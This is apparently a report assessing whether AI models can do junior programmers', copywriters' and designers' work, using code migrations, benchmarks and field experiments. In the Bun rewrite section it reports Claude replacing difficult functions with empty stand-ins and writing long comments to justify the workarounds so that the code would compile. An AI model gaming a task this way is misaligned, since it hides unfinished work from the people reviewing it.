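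Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude wrote up the answers as a guide. He tested the method on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once, in groups where one wrote code, two reviewed it and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the change was wrong.

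None of the first full draft worked. Reorganising it exposed about 16,000 errors that stopped it from compiling, and the copies of Claude worked through these in parallel. They then started on Bun's test suite of about a million checks. Sumner's team had written the tests in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against either version. Within two days of the first full run on the project's test servers, failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

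Sumner mostly watched this process and corrected it. Early on, several copies of Claude used commands that overwrote each other's work, so he banned those commands. When he asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some of the difficult functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. He also read much of the code next to the original, checked that the tests were really running, and decided when to merge.

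The new Rust version had 19 known regressions, meaning things that used to work and no longer did, and the team has fixed them all. One came from an assertion, a line that checks an assumption. The code inside this assertion also carried out a step the program needed. In Zig that code always ran, but the Rust form that Claude chose is left out of the released program, so the released version skipped the step. The step still ran on developers' machines, so a test suite that ran only the developers' version could not have caught the bug.

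This probably didn't displace anyone directly. Sumner says his team would never have stopped other work for a year, and that the realistic alternative was to keep fixing memory bugs indefinitely. But a junior developer could have done that sort of work, fixing the bugs one at a time, and the new version has already removed 128 bugs that users could reproduce in the old one.

### The rewrite of GitHub's Copilot agent

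GitHub took a slower and more conventional route with the software that runs its Copilot coding agent. Whereas Sumner replaced everything at once, GitHub rewrote one component at a time and kept releasing the product throughout. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes the move from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust, which GitHub could not have afforded before agents existed. The project took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026).

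Toub led most of the work. According to Engineer's Codex, he said it took about $120,000 of AI use and roughly three weeks of his own time, and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. In *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Jovanović (2026) objects to headlines that credited one engineer and $120,000. That figure leaves out the colleagues who supported Toub. Toub is also a Distinguished Engineer, one of Microsoft's most senior technical ranks.

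Nobody has shown that a first-year developer with the same budget could run either project. Sumner had written the original Bun, and both men could recognise a plausible but wrong answer. Smaller migrations that get less attention go less well. In OpenAI's own set of database migrations, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.9% and Claude Fable 5.1 57.8%.

### How long a task can a model finish?

The best-known time horizons for programming come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its main figure is the 50% horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. It then runs a model on each task six times and fits a curve to the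 successes and failures. The curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where *t* is the task's length, *p* is the model's chance of success, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and *k* is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a three-hour task and a 90% chance on one of about 80 minutes. An employer who needs nine good results out of ten should therefore look at tasks far shorter than the headline number.

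The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. A model with a two-hour horizon can have very different chances of success on different two-hour tasks. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had varied results on the rest.

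Models' time horizons have grown quickly. According to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours in late 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but found within weeks that this was too cautious. The 12-hour estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

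The interval is so wide because models had become almost too capable for the test to measure. METR (2026) noted in March that the test had only about 230 tasks and that none took a person more than 30 hours. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for models. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5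 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

METR's new version, published on 20 November 2026 as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. Progress is still exponential on tasks whose results can be clearly checked, but models did worse on the open-ended tasks. METR's staff judged evaluations that models had designed and found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports.

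METR describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer with little knowledge of the project could do in two hours. By that measure, the best models began completing tasks that would take a new hire more than a working day in early 2026. But a new hire learns more about the project every week, and the test tasks are self-contained, with precise instructions and automatic marking.

Work inside companies is much messier than benchmark tasks, and models seem to handle only much shorter pieces of it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates of METR's time horizon with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, the estimated horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI saw in-house and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios are uncertain because Naam estimated recent models' METR horizons from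 a different index of capability, and they may not apply to fixing bugs at an insurer because the in-house figures concern research at AI companies. Still, a gap that large is hard to explain by the method alone.

### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

A patch that passes the automated tests may still not be good enough to merge. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers of well-known open-source projects to review 296 model-written patches without telling them which had passed the tests. They would not have merged about half of the patches that passed. Their objections included poor code quality and breaches of the project's conventions (also summarised in *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows*, 2026).

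Maintainers said they would have merged only 68% of the human patches that their projects had already accepted, so their judgments are not perfectly consistent. METR's estimate was still one half after adjusting for this. The models were from 2024 and 2025, so today's would probably do better. The tested models also had only one attempt, whereas a junior developer can fix the naming or delete an unnecessary function in a rejected patch and resubmit it.

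Agents can also answer review comments. Sumner's copies of Claude answered thousands of them, though other copies of Claude wrote the comments. Nobody has measured well how often an agent satisfies a human reviewer in a second or third round of review, or how much of the reviewer's time that takes.

Newer tests are meant to reward code that a maintainer would want. Claude Fable 5 had the best score, 53.5%, on the main part of one of them, FrontierCode, in OpenAI's September comparison. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra an extra instruction for this test, much like the advice a senior developer gives a new colleague. It told the model to follow the project's conventions, reuse existing tools and avoid unrelated cleanup, so as to produce "clean, mergeable code".

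The evidence on writing tests is weaker still. Amplifying sampled 120 merged pull requests from GitHub's Copilot agent in August 2026, and only 31.7% included changes to test files. Some changes, such as corrections to documentation, need no new test. But the sample covers only work that projects accepted, so it probably makes the agent look better than its full output would. The median time to merge was about 75 minutes for requests that a person reviewed and 12 minutes for those that nobody reviewed.

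Relying on a model to test its own code is also risky, because the test can contain the same misunderstanding of the request as the code and still pass. Bun avoided this problem because people had settled what the program should do before the translation began.

### Do developers work faster with AI?

The best-known study of whether AI helps developers finish sooner found that it slowed them down, though models were much weaker then. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for about five years on average. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Becker, Rush and colleagues found in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) that it increased their time by 19%, though the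 developers still believed afterwards that it had saved them 20%.

The trial provides little evidence about juniors. Its participants knew their projects so well that explaining a task to a model could take longer than doing it, and a new hire doesn't have that knowledge. The trial does show that people can be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them, so surveys that rely on developers' own estimates deserve some suspicion.

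METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the original study now took about 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because some developers would no longer take part if it meant working without AI, and many held back the tasks they most wanted AI to help with. METR (2026) has since looked at other methods, such as automated analysis of the records coding agents leave.

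METR's latest pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. It randomly assigned people to Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5 and gave them up to eight hours of their own working time to make a program for training models run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot didn't measure how fast people work without AI, and its single task had an unusually clear target. Even so, a gain of that size between models a few months apart makes the 2025 result a poor guide to work today.

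Some enthusiasts compare a model's cost directly with a junior's pay. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers to which OpenAI gave early access, estimated that GPT-6 Astra costs about $6 an hour. At 33 tokens (word fragments) a second, the model produces about 119,000 tokens an hour, and a million cost $50. The newsletter compared this with $200 to $1,000 a day for a junior AI engineer who starts experiments, watches them and fixes what breaks. But its testers often ran 20 to 50 agents at once, which would cost $120 to $300 an hour at the same rate. One reader replied that the fair comparison is the cost of reliable finished work, including the time people spend reviewing it.

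### Unclear requests, old systems and responsibility

The harder part of a junior's job is handling vague tickets such as "the export is broken for some customers". Someone has to find out which customers, what they expected and whether the old behaviour was a bug or something they had been promised. Engineer's Codex similarly argues that teams building new products learn by trial and error whether a feature should exist or how a screen should feel to use, so an agent has nothing to check its work against. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than earlier models at filling routine gaps and at asking questions when the answer would change the result. This should help with gaps that are visible in the request, but less with assumptions that neither the manager nor the model has noticed.

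Undocumented systems are difficult for a related reason. Few companies have anything like Bun's test suite. In an old billing program, an odd rounding rule may be a bug or something a large client agreed to in 2011, and the code alone may not show which. Engineer's Codex warns that agents tend to miss this kind of hidden behaviour in a rewrite. A new hire also misses it at first, but can ask the colleague who was there and will remember the answer next time. An agent needs somebody to write the answer down where the agent will find it.

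Lack of skill is no longer the main obstacle to models doing security work. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. In the Rails runs, Claude Fable 5 failed all three attempts at a repair task written like a report on a simulated attack, while Fable 5.1 fixed every flaw in it. The remaining difficulty is that ordinary tests check whether a program works for its users, so a program can pass them and still let an attacker in. After merging the Rust version of Bun, Sumner's team went through 11 rounds of AI security review and set up continuous testing with malformed input. Claude proposes fixes for the bugs this testing finds, and people review them.

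The evidence is most limited on long-term maintenance, because the Bun and Copilot rewrites date from 2026 and nobody knows what they will cost to maintain over five years. Sumner had Claude stay close to the original design so that his team would still recognise the code, and he plans to tidy it gradually. A company that lets agents write code its staff do not understand will depend on agents to maintain it, and it can lose access to them. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that when Gergely met Sumner, US export controls had made Fable, the model used for the rewrite, unavailable.

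Finally, a person has to answer for failures. Sumner decided when Bun was ready to merge, and when it breaks a customer's product, the customer will complain to his team. But junior developers seldom carried that responsibility, because a senior approved their changes before release. The need for an accountable person therefore protects the senior's job much more than the junior's.

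## Can models do a junior copywriter's work?

A shop can test advertising copy by showing two versions to a million customers each and comparing the sales. Several companies have tested model-written copy this way. Their customers are arguably better judges of an advertisement than the experts who graded GDPval, who gave models their lowest marks on plain-text files.

Junior copywriters mostly write short pieces from a clear brief, such as descriptions for an online shop, twenty versions of one advertisement or a week of social media posts. They also draft emails and search-engine articles, which help people find a company's website when they look up a topic. Senior writers lead the brand campaigns.

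| Kind of copy | A model's draft | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | Publishable | Supplies correct facts and checks samples |
| Marketing emails | Publishable after a quick read | Picks the offer and approves the text |
| Advertisement variants | Mostly publishable | Supplies search keywords and chooses among versions |
| Social posts | Publishable, often bland | Decides what is worth posting |
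| Search-engine articles | Needs editing | Checks the facts |
| Brand campaigns | Fails without direction | Finds the idea and rejects the obvious versions |
| Long pieces that need reporting | Fails unless the facts are already in documents | Talks to people and decides what the story is |

The first four verdicts rest at least partly on field experiments. The evidence for the other three is thinner.

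In 2023, in the best-known early experiment, the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks, such as press releases, and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time than the others, and graders scored their work 18% higher. The experiment showed that a model could help a writer, but it didn't test whether a model could replace one, because a person still submitted every piece.

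### Product descriptions, push messages and search advertisements

The largest tests took place at an online retailer with customers in more than 100 countries. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) analyses seven randomised experiments there, three of them on copy.

| Copy | Sample | Change in sales | Change in purchase rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | 4.8 million customers | +2.1% | +1.3% |
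| Push messages | 13.7 million customers | +1.6% (could be chance) | +3.0% |
| Titles of Google advertisements | 1.2 million products | −4.5% (could be chance) | −2.3% (could be chance) |

A 2.1% rise in sales is a decent gain for a mature shop, but it doesn't show that the model wrote better than a person. Customers in the test group saw the model's text in addition to whatever a person had written. Nearly half of the retailer's own products had little or no descriptive text, because the suppliers put the information in pictures, so for many products the model did work that the retailer had never paid anyone to do.

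One or two employees used to write a few dozen push messages a month, the notifications that a shop sends to customers' phones, for hundreds of millions of people. In the experiment, the model wrote almost 2.7 million variants, compared with about 2,000 messages written by people. Only about 40% of the test group received the model's messages, so the effect on those who did may be larger than the table shows. A model can clearly do this task in a person's place, but the task took employees only several hours a month.

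The model did worst on titles for Google's shopping advertisements, where its titles got fewer views and clicks than the sellers' own. Sellers build their titles around words that shoppers search for. Fang and colleagues think that the model, which had no special training in advertising, left such words out, and that Google's system may also have ranked AI-written titles lower. The test dates from January 2024, and a current model given a list of proven keywords might well do better.

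### Marketing emails

Wine Access, an online wine retailer, emails its subscribers twice a day, each time about a single bottle. Jean-Pierre Dubé and Ariel Xu of the University of Chicago ran three two-week randomised trials with its 27,500 subscribers, according to Chicago Booth Review's *AI Is Coming for the Marketing Department*. One group got emails written by the company's three staff writers, a second got emails written by a model that had the same facts about the wine, a third got model drafts that a person had edited, and a control group got no emails.

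Profits from the three kinds of email were far above the control group's and generally indistinguishable from one another, so human editing had no detectable benefit. Two trials used a model trained on five years of the company's most successful emails. The third used Claude with a simple prompt, and its registration, *LLMs and e-mail marketing Follow-up Study II*, lists 9,000 customers for each kind of email in February and March 2025. The projected annual profit on the featured wines was about $5.5 million with Claude and $5 million with the staff writers. Lower writing costs and better copy contributed about equally to Claude's advantage.

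The three writers cost $375,000 a year in salary and benefits. Handing their work to Claude would cut that by 83%, or about $311,000, and keeping a person to edit Claude's drafts would cut it by 75%. At an average of $125,000 each, these writers were probably not beginners, so a model that matches them should also match a junior on this task. The saving may be overstated, though, because the writers presumably spend some of their time on work that Claude did not take over. Two emails a day at about three hours each come to 42 hours a week, or roughly one full-time job.

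A language model's emails were shorter and got readers to the purchase button sooner, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Is Email Marketing About to Be Automated?* In at least one trial, a writer reviewed the emails before they went out. That review may matter more than the sales figures show, because a two-week trial is unlikely to include the rare email with the wrong price.

*Generative AI in Email Marketing* (2025) covers three more experiments, with over a million customers of a video game company. In the best cases, emails revised by AI raised open rates by 22% and clicks by 20%. Effects on long-term customer retention varied. A pushier email can get more clicks now but lose subscribers later, and short trials are bad at detecting that loss.

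### Advertisements and social posts

Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, showed 800 people in the US two unlabelled advertisements for the same phone, one made by people and one by AI. The AI's version won 59.1% of the choices. Its lead depended on the sales argument:

- With expert endorsement, 63.0% chose the AI's version.
- With the phone's popularity, 62.5% did.
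- With rational argument, 59.5% did.
- With limited availability, 51.5% did, which could be chance.

GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 wrote the texts, and a researcher with no training in advertising picked the final versions. An image generator made the pictures, and about a third of the participants' comments praised the colours or how well picture and text fitted together, so the result doesn't reflect the copy alone. Participants were also choosing an advertisement, with none of their own money at stake.

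The advantage disappears when advertisements are judged by real clicks. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) describes advertisements that ran on X for 20 days and drew 4.9 million views and 7,546 clicks. Those made by a person working with GPT-4o did neither better nor worse than those made by people working together. Equal results still give employers a reason to assign one person to work that used to take two.

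It also matters who writes the first draft. *Harnessing Abundance* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment in which Chen and Chan measured clicks on advertisements written by experts and novices. Novices who wrote their own copy and got a model's comments on it caught up with the experts. Experts who started from a model's draft did worse than experts who used no AI, apparently because the draft tied them to a generic idea. The models were weaker then, but many agencies now have senior copywriters polish a model's draft.

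### What readers prefer when they don't know the author

In March 2026 *The New York Times* published a quiz with five pairs of short passages. In each pair, a published author such as Cormac McCarthy or Ursula K. Le Guin had written one passage and Claude Opus 4.5 had written the other. More than 86,000 people took the quiz, and 54% preferred Claude's passages. SmarterX concluded from this that the gap between human and AI writing has closed.

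The quiz is too weak to support that conclusion. *Problems with AI prose* explains that Claude was given the human passage and told to "craft its own version using its own voice", so the human author had already decided what happens in the scene. Readers split evenly on the McCarthy passage. FlowingData (2026) adds that such short passages don't need sustained coherence, and expects human writers to do better on longer ones for now.

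A more careful study, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), found that trained and general readers disagree about whether people or models write better. Graduates of creative writing programmes, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote up to 450 words in the style of a well-known author. Then 28 trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared unlabelled pairs. When the models were given only a prompt, the odds that a trained reader preferred the human text were almost eight to one, while general readers leaned towards the models' text.

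The team then trained ChatGPT further on one author's complete works at a time, and both groups preferred the resulting model's writing. The extra training removed habits such as heavy use of clichés. An automatic detector recognised 97% of the ordinary models' texts as AI-written, but only 3% of the texts from models with the extra training.

These models are all old, but the split between general and trained readers is important for copywriting. Wine buyers are general readers, whereas the creative director who approves a campaign is a trained one, so a draft that would sell well can still look poor to the director.

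Blind tests may also measure which text readers think is human, rather than which is better. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants found only about 30% of the human texts easier to read than the AI text beside them, and they tended to assume the easier text was human. Read Max's *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* argues that people want to prefer human writing, so they guess which text is human and then like it better. If so, the preference for smooth prose could reverse once readers associate it with AI.

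In a field test that The Decoder reported, advertisements openly labelled as AI-made got about 31.5% fewer clicks than unlabelled human ones. Meguellati and colleagues found a similar penalty of 21.2 percentage points among people who correctly spotted the AI's advertisement. The EU's AI Act requires clear markings on AI content, so some companies may not be able to rely on results from unlabelled copy.

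### Search articles, brand campaigns and reporting

An email about one wine needs only a few facts, all of which the shop has on file. A search-engine article is longer and makes many claims that aren't on any fact sheet, so an editor has to check each one. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes mushroom-foraging books on Amazon, suspected of being AI-generated, that recommended identifying species by smell or taste, which foraging experts consider life-threatening. A gardening company's blog could repeat such advice in a well-written article.

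Evidence on brand campaigns is mostly opinion. The experiments don't help much, since Meguellati and colleagues used a fictional phone with no history or reputation for the copy to fit. *The new job titles AI is generating for adland*, from the IPA, the British agencies' trade body, concedes that straightforward copy now takes little time or money, and argues that exceptional work is now the baseline. Marketing experts quoted in Indianapolis Business Journal's *Indiana advertising professionals take different paths in adapting to generative AI* also think that copywriters keep their value amid "slop", or low-quality AI content. Both groups sell human creativity, so their confidence is weak evidence.

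Models can imitate the style of journalism. When the Columbia Journalism Review asked readers to tell real news openings from ChatGPT's, nearly 1,500 responses averaged 59.87% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. But the real openings relied on facts that someone had to gather.

Models can do part of that too, when the facts are in public documents. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who had early access to Claude Fable 5.2, asked it to start a business (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026). It proposed a service that tells equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to write the first issues. Mollick stopped it when it asked to send records requests to local governments, so the test didn't cover getting information out of people.

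### Invented claims about a product

Models given a complete fact sheet now mostly stick to the facts. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) compared property listings written by a model with those written by estate agents and found more unsupported claims in the agents' listings. The check treated the listing data as the truth, so an agent who mentioned a quiet garden after visiting the house may have lost marks for a true statement.

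Return rates are another check, since customers often send back products that don't match their descriptions. At Fang and colleagues' retailer, returns fell by 3.9% with the model's product descriptions. Some customers don't bother to return a cheap item, but returns should still have risen if the model had often invented features.

The risk is greater when the fact sheet is incomplete. If it doesn't say whether a jacket is waterproof, a model may write that it is, and the seller is responsible for the claim. A junior copywriter can make the same mistake but can also ask the warehouse. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* lists inaccurate content, non-compliant content and the continued need for human oversight among the problems that sellers and platforms still face.

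### Sameness and brand voice

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) explains that repeated answers from one model converge on the same ideas, and that separately trained models also produce similar answers. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) describes the same convergence in texts that people write with models, even when the models come from different companies. So an agency can't avoid this similarity simply by switching to another company's model.

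Individual writers can't easily tell when a model is making their work more similar to other people's. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises experiments on this. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model made individual stories better but more alike. Anderson and colleagues found that a model's users came up with similar ideas as a group, although each felt more productive. A sales trial wouldn't show this effect either. Claude's wine emails did well when some customers were getting human-written ones, but that advantage could shrink if every wine shop sends the same kind of email.

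Researchers may have overstated homogenization in some studies. One common method turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. According to *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026), that score responds to the length of the texts before their sameness.

Models have recognisable styles. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Fable 5.2 correctly named the author of a single text from 34 candidates 59.9% of the time, compared with about 3% for a blind guess. A brand that wants to sound like itself therefore has to steer the model away from its default style. Otherwise, according to *PersonaMail* (2026), a model may write a polite, generic email that erases the sender's humour and casualness.

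A company with a large archive can fix much of this. At Wine Access, no customers or uninvolved employees complained or asked about the model's emails. Chakrabarty and colleagues could train a model on an author's style for a median of $81. But a new brand has no archive, so someone has to create its voice first.

### Knowing when a piece is dull

Mollick also asked Fable 5.2 to turn a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941 into something fun and engaging. It built a website covering 35 major works, and Mollick's checks found no major errors. But the first version was "accurate and joyless", a fifteen-week course with tests. When Mollick said the pages were boring, it produced a children's game with bells to ring. It commented confidently on the rhythm and word choice of the poems but ignored what Auden had said about those poems.

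Fable corrected each problem in minutes, but it had found none of them itself, even though it had critic agents check every word. Mollick wonders whether his instructions were partly to blame, but he had asked for fun at the start.

Like models, junior copywriters hand in dull drafts, and a senior tells them so. Rewriting with a model takes very little effort, but someone still has to read the draft and notice that it is dull, and having people involved doesn't guarantee that they will. *Agencies find AI overuse is leading to brief bloat* (Bradley, 2026) reports agencies' complaints that the briefs they work from, which agencies and marketers now often write with AI, have become bloated.

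### How agencies have reorganised

At the London advertising agency Catalyst, one junior now handles five client accounts that used to need a small team, according to The News International's *AI is quietly wiping out entry-level jobs, experts warn* (2026). AI does the research, writes the first draft of the copy and gathers the data. Tobias Green, the founder, calls this "a reverse Mechanical Turk", after the eighteenth-century chess machine with a person hidden inside, because Catalyst's clients see the person but not the AI.

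This is an anecdote from one founder. The article gives no figures for the quality of the work or the junior's hours, and doesn't report whether the agency cut staff or won more clients. The anecdote is consistent with the fall in freelance writing jobs and with the experiments, in which models did well on the short, well-specified copy that takes up much of a junior's week.

M+C Saatchi Abel, a South African agency, says in Bizcommunity's *If AI takes the junior jobs, who learns the craft?* that clients want more work, faster, on tighter budgets, which makes automation an obvious response. Some founders build new agencies around AI from the start. Restless, a British social media agency that launched in April 2026, uses its own software to simulate a brand's audience and shape its messages, according to MediaCat's *‘We binned off OpenClaw within two weeks’*.

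Agencies that automate first drafts lose the exercise that used to train their writers. According to MediaPost's *How Cutting Entry-Level Agency Jobs Impacts The Entire Industry* (2026), a report from the 4As, the American agencies' association, suggests that agencies have already ended their apprenticeship model. Cheney Hamilton of the research firm Bloor told The News International that AI increases what a junior can produce but not their ability to spot errors.

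Catalyst's junior may also be unusual. IPA's *Supercharging young talent in the AI age* cites a 2025 census of more than 14,000 people in British advertising, which found that junior staff were the most likely to believe AI could take over their whole job and the least likely to use it.

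## Can models do a junior designer's work?

Most advertisements need a picture and a layout as well as words, and at an agency much of that work goes to junior designers. They resize finished advertisements for different websites, cut products out of their backgrounds, search for stock photographs, draw icons and charts, and make the changes clients ask for. In architecture and product design, junior designers also draw floor plans and build 3D models from other people's sketches.

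Models now make pictures that most people can't tell from photographs, and they can produce a usable poster, logo or simple chart from a precise brief. They do much worse when the work has to fit something that already exists, such as a customer's ring, a measured bathroom or a company's house style.

### Why a picture is only part of a design

An image generator is a model, trained on huge numbers of captioned images, that turns a written description into a picture. Many generators start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture that fits the description is left. Emberson and Das (2026), in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, report that US adults recognised images from early versions of the generator Midjourney about 71% of the time. The figure is 54% for models released since 2025, and guessing would give 50%.

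What comes out is a grid of coloured dots. That is enough for the picture at the top of a blog post, but clients usually need other things from a designer as well:

- They need files they can edit. If the shop's phone number changes, somebody has to retype it, and in a flat picture the number is just more coloured dots.
- They may need exact dimensions. A picture of a kitchen contains no record that the wall is 3.2 metres long.
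- A set has to match. A generator usually starts from new noise each time, so a second view of the same house can have different windows.
- The work has to follow the client's style, including habits that nobody has written down.
- They ask for revisions. If a generator redraws the whole picture in order to move a logo, it can change parts that the client has already approved.

Newer generators can edit one area and leave the rest alone, which helps with revisions but doesn't supply measurements. Earlier tests of models mostly covered interpreting photographs or making a picture from a description, so *Graphic-Design-Bench* (Deganutti, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) tests the professional needs of layout, accurate lettering, designs made of separate layers, valid vector graphics and animation.

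### Designing in code

A language model can avoid several of these problems by writing the design as code. In SVG, a common format for vector graphics, a drawing is a text file that lists each shape with its position, size and colour, so a designer can make a circle larger by changing one number.

In *Claude Fable 5.2 for Designers*, Zieminski (2026), who builds AI products, tested the model on the day it came out. Zieminski wrote seven briefs for an invented technology festival as one would for a junior designer, with "numbers, not adjectives". The poster brief, for example, set a canvas of 600 by 800 units with six columns and 48-pixel margins, allowed one accent colour and banned gradients.

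The poster passed after one correction, to an em dash in the festival's dates that should have been an en dash. Every label sat on the edge of a column, and Fable had moved the headline six pixels left so that the curve of its first letter looked aligned with the small text above, which the brief hadn't asked for. The logo, a letter S built from two arcs of the same radius, also passed after one correction and stayed legible at 16 pixels. Six of the eight icons, which had to look like one family, passed.

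In the first version of the logo, a label was hidden underneath the letter. Fable had written the coordinates without seeing the resulting page, and Zieminski found that sending back one screenshot fixes most such errors. The model could review movement only through still frames. These are one person's judgments, and the festival was invented, so the model had no existing brand to match. Code suits anything that a grid can describe, but it can't produce a photograph.

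### Operating design software

An agent can instead work in the programs that designers use, where it can see what it has made through screenshots. It can also build an object once and render it from several angles, which keeps the views consistent.

| The client needs | Image generator | Agent writing code | Agent running design software |
|---|---|---|---|
| A realistic picture | Yes | No | Yes, if it can build a good 3D model |
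| An editable file | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| Exact dimensions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Matching views of one object | Often not | Yes, by reusing the same shapes | Yes, by reusing the same model |

Using a screen didn't help agents in 2025 because they were so poor at it. When Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-5 on the Remote Labor Index, the model completed four projects (1.7%) by typing commands and two (0.8%) by operating a desktop.

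In roughly 400 evaluations, reviewers rejected the agents' work because it was of poor quality in 45.6% of cases, incomplete in 35.7%, and inconsistent from file to file in 14.8%. In 17.6%, the files were corrupt, empty or unusable. The percentages overlap because one deliverable could have several faults. Some agents sent an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, or childlike drawings made from basic shapes.

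By July 2026 the Center for AI Safety was giving agents Blender and FreeCAD for 3D work, Inkscape and Scribus for graphics, and Kdenlive for video, all of which are free. Many studios use paid programs such as Photoshop and AutoCAD, so even a good score wouldn't show that an agent could take over a colleague's half-finished file.

### The engagement ring

The center has published the results of three design projects from the index.

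In one project, the client had an engagement ring with an emerald-cut stone, which is rectangular with trimmed corners, and wanted to see it with a marquise cut, a narrow shape with a point at each end. The designer received one image with a photo and a table of specifications. The client wanted a new 3D model and photorealistic renders in rose and yellow gold. (A render is a picture that software calculates from a 3D model.)

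Replacing the stone also means redesigning the metal around it. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 each delivered a 3D model and a render, and Fable 5's ring was far better than those of earlier models. But the center judged it unprofessional because of its prongs, the small claws that hold the stone in place. Fable 5 made simple rounded prongs, which the center calls "low-effort". Jewellers often put V-shaped prongs over the tips of a marquise because the tips chip easily, so the person making the ring would notice the problem even if a casual viewer of the render might not.

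### The tree-care animation

Skyline Tree Services wanted a flat, two-dimensional animated advertisement of about 60 seconds that would take viewers through the company's process and make them trust the brand. The only input was a recording of the voiceover, so the designer had to invent the characters, scenes and look, and time them to the speech.

This kind of animation suits agents that write code, since flat shapes are easy to describe in numbers. The center found that the pictures improved noticeably from model to model, and that the movement became smoother and fitted the voice better. Still, Fable 5's version would not have been accepted as finished work, though the center doesn't name a particular fault. If the agent could check movement only through still frames, as Zieminski found with the later Fable 5.2, it could easily have missed awkward timing.

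A much freer brief gave a much better result in November. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 for the most impressive thing he could share with his readers, and from that single prompt it made a video with a twist ending that he rated at the level of a human expert. The model was newer, which may account for some of the difference. But Mollick had also left the subject and form open, so Fable could choose something it could do well, whereas Skyline needed an advertisement about tree care that fitted its own recording.

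### The floor plan and the bathroom

The third client supplied 12 files, including a scanned cadastral plan (the official drawing of a property), site photos and measurements. The client wanted a clean floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts and photorealistic renders of a redesigned bathroom.

Each newer model drew a more accurate floor plan and built a more detailed 3D model, and Fable 5 did best. Its work still fell short of the professional's, and the center again gives no specific reason. A project like this can fail in many ways because the plan, layouts and renders must all match the same measurements. One typical failure among the 2025 agents was a floor plan that didn't match the client's sketch.

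GPT-5.5 made a good-looking picture of a bathroom with an image generator, and the center describes the picture as a faked render. The 3D model it delivered with the picture was a set of misshapen blocks with no surface materials.

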